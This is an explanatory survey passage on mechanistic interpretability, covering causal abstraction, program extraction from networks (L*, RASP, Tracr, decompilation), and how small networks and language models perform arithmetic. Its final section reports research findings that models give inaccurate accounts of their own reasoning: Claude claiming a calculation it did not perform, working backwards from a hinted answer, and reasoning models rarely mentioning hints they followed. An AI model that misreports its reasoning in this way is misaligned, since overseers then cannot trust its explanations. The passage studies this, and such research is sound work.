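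The rule could also exclude real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence by giving each symbol a direction and each position a size, which a linear mapping cannot separate. As of 2025, they knew of no such variable in a large language model. Even if the rule fits most networks, it is still an assumption about how networks store information, and swaps alone cannot justify it.

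Newer results show that linear mappings can also be misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model in which a number, g, records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. Nothing in the model uses g. Another number, s, makes the next verb plural if it is positive and singular if it is negative. Suppose g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and s is −0.5 for both. A mapping can rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate depends on g + s and the other on g − s. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. Copying the woman's sum into the man's sentence, while keeping g − s the same, gives g = 0 and s = 0.5. This makes the verb plural, so the model appears to use plural verbs for women even though it never does.

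Sutter and colleagues found mappings like this in real models. In one test they used Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and looked for a variable representing the 1 that people carry from the ones column to the tens. For example, 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. They could not find such a variable with rotations alone, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two directions worked well in several layers.

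Sutter and colleagues then examined the two directions in the layer where the mapping worked best. One separated sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and the other, at right angles to it, changed the answer by ten. The mapping had connected them. When they removed both directions from Llama, its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. They could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible account of addition would predict. The removal test isn't conclusive, because models sometimes compensate for missing parts, but Llama probably doesn't use these two directions to carry. It may still carry in some other way.

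One could tighten the rule further by requiring linear maps that cannot make any vector longer, like those in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). This would exclude mappings that work by magnifying a small difference, but not the example with g and s, where a rotation is enough.

### New inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements every algorithm for which some translation exists, because each translation gives a way to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. People want to use an explanation to predict what the network will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after more training, and most translations don't help with that.

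If a child really judges whether two pairs of shapes and faces are alike in this way by checking each pair and comparing the results, the child should also manage with arrows in place of faces. Likewise, a network that carries out the algorithm must feed new kinds of input into the same intermediate variables, and a contrived mapping gives no reason to expect this. Sutter and colleagues' 2025 experiments support this point. Their non-linear mappings for sentences about Juana and Kristi worked on new sentences with familiar names, but scored poorly when the test names had not appeared in the mapping's training. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite some positive evidence from a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would get variants of a task right, for instance when prices were in lira instead of dollars.

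This is the most useful of the replies because it gives a reason to prefer some mappings without assuming how networks store things. But researchers must decide which new inputs are a fair test, and two algorithms may predict the network's outputs on all of them equally well. Accuracy can also conflict with simplicity. The network that divides by 3 after training on 4,000 numbers sometimes makes mistakes, so an algorithm with a list of exceptions might fit it better than long division. Long division might still be the better guide to what the network does with most numbers, if the network's steps resemble long division at all.

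Some of the remaining variety is harmless. Chalmers pointed out that one computer can run several programs at once, and that whether it runs any particular one is still an objective question. Two descriptions may also differ only in detail, as the subtraction and remainder versions of Euclid's algorithm do. Méloux and colleagues also mention the possibility that rival explanations are like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same experimental results. That comparison works less well for the question of which steps a network takes, because the two algorithms for "exclusive or" involve different steps.

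### What is a fact and what is a choice

Once researchers fix the mapping, the inputs and the swaps, whether the algorithm predicts the network's answers is a fact about the network. GPT-2's score for a + b in layer 8, for example, doesn't depend on which interpretation someone prefers. But researchers still have to choose which mappings to consider. If they allow every one-to-one mapping, "the network runs algorithm A" means little more than that the network computes the same function as A and keeps track of its inputs. Allowing only rotations makes the claim much stronger, and it is then often false.

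The sentence also treats two claims as one. The first is that changing certain activations changes the answer as A predicts, and the second is that the network uses those activations in this way when nobody interferes. For the carry in Llama, the first claim is true and the second is probably false. Swaps test the first claim directly, but testing the second takes further experiments, such as removing the activations or replacing part of the network with the proposed program.

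## Extracting programs from trained networks

To run a proposed algorithm in place of all or part of a network, researchers need a complete program. Since the 1990s they have developed methods that extract such a program from the network, so they don't have to guess the algorithm in advance.

### Automata from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks and finite automata both read a string one symbol at a time, so an automaton is a natural form for the extracted program. One early method cut the range of each activation into intervals and treated every combination of intervals as a state. Fifty activations with two intervals each give 2⁵⁰ combinations. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) tested this method on networks of that size and larger. The method often produced automata with over 60,000 states and still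 had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

Their own method queries the network using L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* identifies an unknown automaton from answers to two kinds of question: whether the automaton accepts a given string, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty string and rejects 1, so the automaton needs at least two states. Further tests show that 11 and 0 behave like the empty string, so L* proposes an automaton that changes state at every 1.

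Running the network on a string shows whether the network accepts it, but nobody can compare the network with a proposed automaton on every possible string. Weiss and colleagues instead search for a string on which the two disagree. To guide the search, they divide the network's activations into regions and split a region only when an input shows that it is too coarse.

The method found the right automaton for each of seven standard test languages (a language here is a set of strings) in under two seconds. It recovered 36 of 54 randomly generated languages exactly within a 30-second limit.

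The search also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted 25.net and 5x.nem, neither of which contains an @. L* then proposed a 134-state automaton that did hardly better than chance before time ran out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

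When the method succeeds, the automaton also provides some information about the network's steps. If two strings need different answers when some continuation is added to both, a recurrent network must be in different states after reading them. The smallest automaton has different states for exactly these pairs of strings. This argument does not apply to transformers, which can access the whole text and do not have to compress it into one state.

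### RASP, Tracr and MIPS

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language for transformers. Its instructions apply to every position in a text at once. Some select which other positions to look at and combine the values there, as attention does. Others compute a value at each position separately, as the feed-forward layers do. The online explainer *Thinking Like Transformers*, which has the same title as their paper, describes the ideal as a language in which every program compiles to a specific transformer.

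In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues built such a compiler, Tracr, for a large part of RASP. It turns a program into transformer weights, so the program is a known correct description of the resulting network. The blog post *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* suggests compiling random programs to obtain many pairs of networks and descriptions. But a method that works on these networks may fail on trained ones, because Tracr arranges the weights to mirror the program.

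In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues used a system called MIPS to extract short Python programs from trained recurrent networks. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains that MIPS approximates a network's activations with a finite set of states, then applies symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits given numbers.

### Translating a transformer exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from transformers they had trained in the usual way. Each network had at most four layers and learned a single task, such as sorting numbers or copying a string. The method translates the network exactly into a dialect of RASP, then shortens the program.

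The program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. The network adds the two into a single vector. Attention averages these vectors, and averaging a sum gives the same result as averaging each part and then adding, so the program can follow the token and the position through each head separately and give each result its own variable. Every route through the network gets a variable in this way.

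Layer normalisation is an obstacle to this. Before each operation, the transformer subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its spread. Since the spread depends on everything in the vector, the contributions can no longer be separated. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that dividing by a constant would give practically the same outputs. They prove that if it gives exactly the same outputs, the program computes the same function as the network. A linear formula also recovers the network's vectors at every layer from the program's variables, so the program's steps correspond to the network's.

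The exact program can be very long. In a layer with four heads, each variable is kept and also produces one new variable per head, for a total of five. Treating the ordinary units' response to each variable separately doubles this to ten. The two original variables therefore become 20 after one layer and 20,000 after four. Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables that could affect where it attends. The fourth layer receives 2,000 variables, so its four heads need 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, lines.

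One network of this size, which finds the most frequent letter in a string, translates into an exact program of 16,201,616 lines. The network's layers contain only about three million weights, so the program is longer than the list of weights.

### Shortening the program

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues put a gate on each connection in the network and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs similar to the original ones. When a gate closes a connection, it replaces whatever passed through it with a constant. They start with connections between whole components and then move on to single routes, so they never have to write out the full program.

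They then try to replace what is left with simple operations from a small library, such as "look at the position just before this one" or "keep only the largest entry". They count a decompilation as successful if the program gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs, a threshold they chose by common sense. If an answer has several tokens, all of them must match.

The program of 16,201,616 lines shrank to three. A one-layer network for the same task started with 56 lines and ended with essentially the same three. Here they are in words, applied to the string "bacaba" between a start marker and an end marker:

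| Line | Instruction | Result for "bacaba" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average all the tokens so far with equal weight, to get each token's share of the text. | a 3/8, b 2/8, c 1/8, each marker 1/8 |
| 2 | Multiply each letter's share by 10,000 to get its score, and give the markers no score. | a 3,750, b 2,500, c 1,250 |
| 3 | Turn the scores into probabilities. | a almost 1 |

A person could follow these instructions and see why they work, but the instructions do not reproduce the network's mistakes. The one-layer network got 98.4% of strings with 101 to 150 tokens right, while its program scored 100% after rounding, so the two compute slightly different functions.

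Another program checks brackets nested at most four deep. It also begins by averaging the tokens, which gives each token's share of the input rather than its count. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as a unit. If the input so far is the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. The surplus of opening brackets is 1/4, or one unit, so one bracket is still open. The network allows another opening bracket if the surplus is below four units, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is exactly zero.

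A finite automaton can do the same job by moving up or down one state at each bracket. The transformer instead recomputes the nesting depth at every position from all the brackets so far, so the two compute the same function in different steps.

The extracted program for copying a string of distinct tokens, such as 14 23 6 9, uses attention twice. It first labels each position with the token before it. It then finds the position labelled with the token it has just written and copies the token at that position. After writing 23, for example, it finds the position labelled 23, which holds 6, and writes 6. Researchers had already found this mechanism, known as an induction head, in language models.

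The procedure a network uses can change during training even when its performance does not. One network learned to copy strings in which tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens may not. After 3,300 training steps, it copied almost perfectly and found its place in the string by making two separate comparisons and adding the results. With further training, its accuracy stayed about the same, but it began combining three neighbouring tokens into a single representation and comparing those representations.

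### When decompilation works

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They did this because of an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when the task has a short RASP program.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Best network handled longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
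| Formal languages, defined by simple rules | 17 | 14 | 9 |

None of the networks in the main comparison that failed on longer inputs could be turned into a program. This pattern was less consistent when Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On one task, which involves three interleaved strings, none of the ten networks handled longer inputs, but two could be turned into programs. On another, copying strings with unique pairs, all ten handled longer inputs, but only seven could be turned into programs. Generalising to longer inputs is therefore a good sign that a network can be turned into a program, but neither guarantees the other.

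The line counts also make some programs look simpler than they are, because one line can contain a large table. The sorting program has five lines, but one uses a table of about 22,500 entries, one for every pair of numbers. Another line is still a small neural network, for which the library had no replacement. Across all the published programs, library operations replaced 34% of the tables that control attention and 19% of the operations that ordinary units perform. In two programs, these replacements lowered agreement with the original network to 80% and 86%, below the threshold for success.

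### What a failed extraction shows

Huang and colleagues attribute most failures to extract a program to the networks themselves. They argue that a network that can't handle longer inputs probably relies on a patchwork of heuristics, so there is no short program to find. They accept that the method can also miss a program, for instance if layer normalisation performs part of the computation.

Some evidence supports their reading. When they left layer normalisation as it was and only closed gates, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. They also took six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but poor on longer ones, and tried to match them only on the shorter inputs. They could then decompile three of the networks, but the simplified versions of the other three still almost never matched the originals on these inputs.

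The bracket networks show why a failure can be hard to interpret. The method worked for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not for 3, where making layer normalisation linear changed the outputs too much. Yet the network for depth 3 scored 100% at every length tested. Changing "four units" to "three units" in the program for depth 4 gives a short program for depth 3, so the failure doesn't show that the function lacks one. The network may compute the function in a more complicated way, or in a simple way that relies on layer normalisation.

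Whether a short program exists also depends on the programming language. One of the networks that the method failed to decompile accepts strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. An automaton needs only two states for this, to record whether the last such symbol was a 0. But earlier theoretical work indicates that no program can do it in C-RASP, a dialect of RASP based on counting. So there may be no short program of the kind the method looks for, even though a very short procedure computes the function.

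### Transformers built for extraction

Zhang and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by changing the network before training. An ordinary transformer adds all its intermediate results into one vector, but their Discrete Transformer keeps a growing list of separate numbers. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small group of units usually reads two numbers and adds one new number to the list. At the start of training, each selection blends several items, and training gradually narrows it to one.

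A program checks whether each attention head always attends to the position a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest value among recent positions. Symbolic regression finds a formula for each group of units. The extraction then works backwards from the output to assemble these pieces into Python code.

One network learned to compute "exclusive or" on the current bit x and the previous bit p. With two identical terms combined, the extracted code is:

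v = 3.57 × (p − 0.41) × (x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p

Multiplying out the arbitrary-looking numbers gives x + p − 2xp, apart from rounding, and this formula is correct for all four pairs of bits.

Zhang and colleagues compared their extracted programs with those from MIPS:

| Kind of task | Tasks | MIPS: perfect programs | Discrete Transformer: perfect programs | Discrete Transformer's other scores |
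|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic | 8 | 6 | 6 | 67% (div_3), 2% (magnetic) |
| Non-linear rules | 16 | 15 | 14 | 98% (balanced parentheses), 99% (bit addition) |
| Continuous quantities | 5 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Typical errors below 0.01 |

On the 24 whole-number tasks, the Discrete Transformer produced 20 perfect programs and MIPS produced 21. Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer can also handle continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. The comparison leaves out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes, and the sequences were usually only ten items long. Zhang and colleagues note that tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the sequences get longer.

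The network's design affects which algorithm it learns. To find the larger of x and p, the network normally uses its units to compute p + max(0, x − p). When Zhang and colleagues removed the units, it learned to copy the larger value directly with attention. Someone who wants an algorithm of a particular form could therefore benefit from choosing the design. For the same reason, the results are weak evidence about ordinary transformers, which have many more ways to solve a task.

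### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to describe individual attention heads in existing language models. They recorded each head's attention patterns on simple children's stories. They then gave a summary of these patterns to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it for a Python function that predicts them from the text alone. That model could revise the function once, after seeing the function's best and worst predictions. They produced 1,664 programs for four models, one for each head, at a cost of about $150.

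To score a program, they divide the overlap between its predicted attention and the real attention by the total area the two cover:

fit = sum of the smaller weights ÷ sum of the larger weights

If a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0, the fit is 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or 54%. This measure is strict, since a fit of 70% means the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place.

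For 96% of GPT-2's heads, a program written for another head fit better than the head's own program. Using the best-fitting program for each head, Hayes and colleagues report average fits of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Their appendix gives lower averages for the first two, 61% and 67%. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, was much harder to fit.

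They then ran the models with programs in place of some of the heads, starting with the best fits. They tracked perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average, for example from 10 to 11.6. When they used programs for the wrong type of head, it rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

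Comparing the programs with wrong attention patterns makes them look better than they are, because a wrong pattern misdirects the model. A fairer baseline is to delete the same heads by setting their contribution to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama, perplexity rose less with programs than with deletion at every level of replacement tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Many of the best-fitting programs only attend to the first token, as heads often do when they are contributing nothing useful.

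Hayes and colleagues also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They could replace 30–40% of the heads without a significant loss, and concluded that the programs capture almost everything those heads do. But deleting heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them until about half of GPT-2's heads, or a third of TinyLlama's, were gone. This undermines the conclusion for those two models, because the questions can't show that a program captures what a head does if the model answers them about as well without the head. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama are better evidence.

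The programs also describe only which tokens a head attends to. The network's own weights still compute the vectors that the head averages and process the result, and the units outside the attention heads are unchanged. In GPT-2, the weights that determine attention patterns make up a sixth of each layer, so using programs for the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads replaces only about 4% of the weights in the layers.

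### The distance to a whole language model

In a blog post with the same title as the decompilation paper, Bakalova (2026) limits the paper's positive result to small models and simple tasks. Translating the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, exactly and in the same way would give a program of about 6 × 10³² lines. The staged method would not require writing out these lines, but it would still require finding a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour.

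Layer normalisation may be a smaller problem than the size of the program. Luca Baroni and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can be retrained to work without layer normalisation, with little loss of performance. A more basic difficulty is that language models learn grammar, facts about the world and many different skills. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express a whole model.

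Huang and colleagues consider it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are the best evidence for this, since they work like the extracted program for copying. But that program replaced a network that only copied. Extracting a short program from a language model would require separating it from everything else the same heads and units do, which Huang and colleagues have not yet tried.

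The work on attention heads has reached larger models by describing much less of each model. Even so, Hayes and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of heads have fits below 60%, and that they have not fully described the attention heads of any model. Their largest model has 3 billion weights, while DeepSeek-V4 has about 500 times as many.

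## How small networks and language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test of whether researchers can recover a network's procedure, because people already have exact procedures to compare it with. A network that gets every sum right may be following one short procedure, combining many rules that each cover some of the sums, or looking up each sum in a table.

### Addition on a circle

Adding modulo 7 means adding and keeping the remainder after division by 7, so 5 + 4 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It eventually got almost all of the other pairs right, which a table of the training examples could not do. They then worked out its method from its weights and activations.

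The network turns each number a into an angle w × a, where w is a whole number k of full turns divided by 113. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines two numbers using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), adds up these scores for several values of k, and picks the c with the highest total. The right answer always has the highest total because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns.

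Modulo 7, with k = 1, each number is about 51.4° further round the circle than the one before. The number 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 sits at 205.7°. Together they make 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The possible answers score as follows:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
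| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One value of k is enough to find the answer here, but using several makes the gap between the right answer's score and the others much wider. The wider gap matters more modulo 113, because with k = 1 the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

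A formula of this kind accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 units with formulas that each used a single k, which raised the error by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five values of k from the scores seriously hurt performance, while removing everything else cut the error by 70%. The formula is therefore slightly better at the task than the network. It is short, and a clerk with a table of cosines could follow it, so it is an effective procedure.

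Earlier in training, the same network relied on something closer to a table. It memorised its examples in the first 1,400 rounds, then built up the circle method over the next 8,000. Its score on new sums stayed low during this second stage because the memorised answers still interfered, and it jumped only when the network lost those answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute their disappearance to a penalty on large weights, since the circle method needs smaller weights than memorising does.

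### Different procedures for the same sums

Similar networks don't always learn this method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. One with ordinary attention learned the method above, which they call the Clock. Another, whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight, learned a method they call the Pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. The halfway points of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to tell which line the point is on. This is hard when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because the halfway point is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The scores reflect this:

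Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. With k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, but the Pizza gives it 0.90 for the first sum and 0.22 for the second. Two networks that agree on every answer can therefore score those answers differently, which is one way Zhong and colleagues told the networks apart. When they kept a single circle of the second network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

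The second network got 33% of sums right with only that one circle and 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. It ran several imperfect copies of one procedure and added up their scores. Changing the strength of attention or the width of the network could switch it abruptly from one method to the other, and some networks used neither.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but the networks do something similar. Units with the same k respond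 to a group of answers that lie close together on that k's circle, and the groups for different values of k overlap at the right answer. The theory predicts that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they confirmed this in several kinds of network.

The earlier distinction can still be right, because in Seiller's terms the Clock and the Pizza can both be refinements of the shared algorithm. The shared algorithm is enough to predict roughly how many circles a network needs, but it doesn't specify how the network combines two angles. Predicting that 6 + 3 will get a weaker score than 5 + 4 requires the more detailed description.

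Researchers can also miss a procedure by using the wrong coordinates. When they looked for circles of the original numbers in networks that multiply modulo a prime, the networks seemed to use nearly every value of k, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern appears once each number is replaced by an exponent, and that the network multiplies by adding these exponents on a circle. Modulo 7, for example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply them, one adds the exponents to get 9, then subtracts 6 because 3⁶ is 1. The answer is 3³, which is 6, the remainder when 5 × 4 = 20 is divided by 7.

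### Rules of thumb in language models

A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text, and its methods look less tidy than a small network's. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models with 6 to 70 billion weights. The researchers ran a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activation with its value from another prompt, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position. Ordinary units in the second half of the network then produce the answer, and about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to do this.

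Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those numbers. If a second unit raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers between 140 and 160, then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise, although no single unit is specific to it.

Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the important units to a type of rule like these. When they switched off all the units of one type, accuracy on the sums the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Applying the rules, adding up their support for each number and choosing the number with the most is an effective procedure for the model's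 output. It is not one for arithmetic, because the wrong number sometimes gets the most support, for reasons that are unclear. The researchers expected mistakes where few rules applied, but on average more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right. On the sums it got wrong, the rules gave the right answer only slightly weaker support.

People chose the types of rule in this study, and a unit counted as following a rule if the match exceeded 60%. The models received each number as a single token, so they had no separate digits to work through. Models that read digits one at a time may behave differently. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes a small transformer, trained only to add multi-digit numbers, whose method the researchers could verify completely, including the rare cases.

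Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined some of the same models and described a single procedure, a form of the Clock. They found that the models represent each number as a position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 and on a line that tracks size, and represent the sum in the same way. To test this on GPT-J, they replaced the activations for a number with the values their formula predicts. For addition, this kept about 86% of the effect of the real activations, more than a general-purpose summary of the activations with as many dimensions. The general-purpose summary did better for dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, so their formula misses something about how the model represents numbers for that task.

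The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A unit that responds to sums ending in 8 looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but like part of a circle when examined with the units for other digits. *Arithmetic in the Wild* provides evidence that some such units work together in a regular way. It identifies 28 units in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, in groups that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Within each group, the units' outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum's place on the group's circle. Switching off the 28 units cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in the layer cut it only to 86%. These removals are important evidence because the researchers had found the units with a trained mapping, and such mappings can be misleading.

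The same units help to answer "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied part of its state from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, it output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It often output the right sum even when the state came from a month question it had answered wrong, which suggests that it had added correctly and failed at the conversion. A table of months would not need to contain the number 14, so this looks like a two-step program, although nobody has yet worked out how the second step works.

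*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that three Llama models use the same set of components for sums written in symbols, in code and as word problems. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns against calling such a mechanism "the" addition circuit, because it consists of parallel calculations, none of which determines the answer alone. For 18 + 4, the calculation with period 2 shows only that the answer is even, and the one with period 5 shows only that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The best description so far is a small collection of procedures of the same form, supplemented by rougher rules.

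### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's ordinary units. The substitute has up to 30 million features, only a few hundred of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they traced which features contributed to which others, then checked the result by suppressing those features in the original model.

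"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two main paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 + 59. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other works out the last digit, since 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. A person could add this way without carrying. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the one nearest the estimate is correct as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89, which is off by 6, would lead to 85.

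When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. The estimate was mostly unaffected. When they suppressed "ends in 9", the model output 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 would give 92. The two paths are clearly separate to some degree, but the two-path explanation doesn't predict every result.

The last-digit path contains a lookup table, with entries such as "6 and 9 give 5", but that does not make the whole method a lookup table. Schoolbook addition also relies on a memorised table of 100 one-digit sums, whereas a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that the model also uses the entry for 6 and 9 in quite different settings, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it has to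 add 36 to 1959 to get the year, 1995. Replacing this entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998. One would expect a step in a procedure to be reused in this way. The estimate is harder to classify, because it comes from many overlapping features of varying precision, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the whole as heuristics "rather than a coherent procedural program".

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. But the addition features are probably not artefacts of the substitute model, because Arora and colleagues found the same kinds of signal, for the last digit and the tens digit, in the ordinary units of Llama 3.1 8B.

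Models may partly return to the schoolbook method for longer sums. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines models that add several numbers and write the answer one token at a time. It describes their state at each digit by three quantities a pupil would use: the total of that column, the carry from the previous column and the correct digit. But, as in the earlier tests on Llama, a model may not use a carry that researchers find in its activations. The Llama models in these studies date from 2024, so newer models may add differently.

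### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 and then asked how it had got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation and found the same two paths as before. The reply describes a correct effective procedure, but the network gets the same result by different steps.

They suggest that this happens because the model learns the two skills separately. It learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, whereas training directly shapes how it adds, without any description to copy. Nothing in this process forces the explanation to match the calculation. In this case, the explanation also came after the answer, so it cannot have helped produce it.

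Steps that a model writes before its answer can help it compute that answer, as the quotients and remainders did for Qiu and colleagues' division network. Other written steps don't help it compute the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contrasts two problems. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found a feature for the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Given a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that led to the hinted answer.

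Researchers can test whether a model uses a written step by changing that step. Suppose a model has written "6 + 9 = 15" and a researcher changes the 15 to 16. If the final answer changes from 95 to 96, the model was using that line. If the answer stays at 95, the model may have ignored the line or corrected the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses inserted errors of this kind and reports that the role of written steps depends on how difficult the task is. That makes sense, since a model that can compute the answer in a single pass doesn't need the written steps.

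Another test is to delete a step and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that this can make useful steps look unused, because a model that reaches the answer by two routes can lose one and still succeed. It also found that models of the same active size differed in how much they relied on their steps.

A model's written steps can also influence its answer and still leave out the main reason for it. In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which are trained to write long solutions before answering, mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. If such a model works backwards from the hint, its written steps may still lead to the answer, but the hint determined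 which steps it wrote. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) therefore separates tests of the whole text from tests of single steps. Deleting an entire solution may change the answer even if only its last line mattered.

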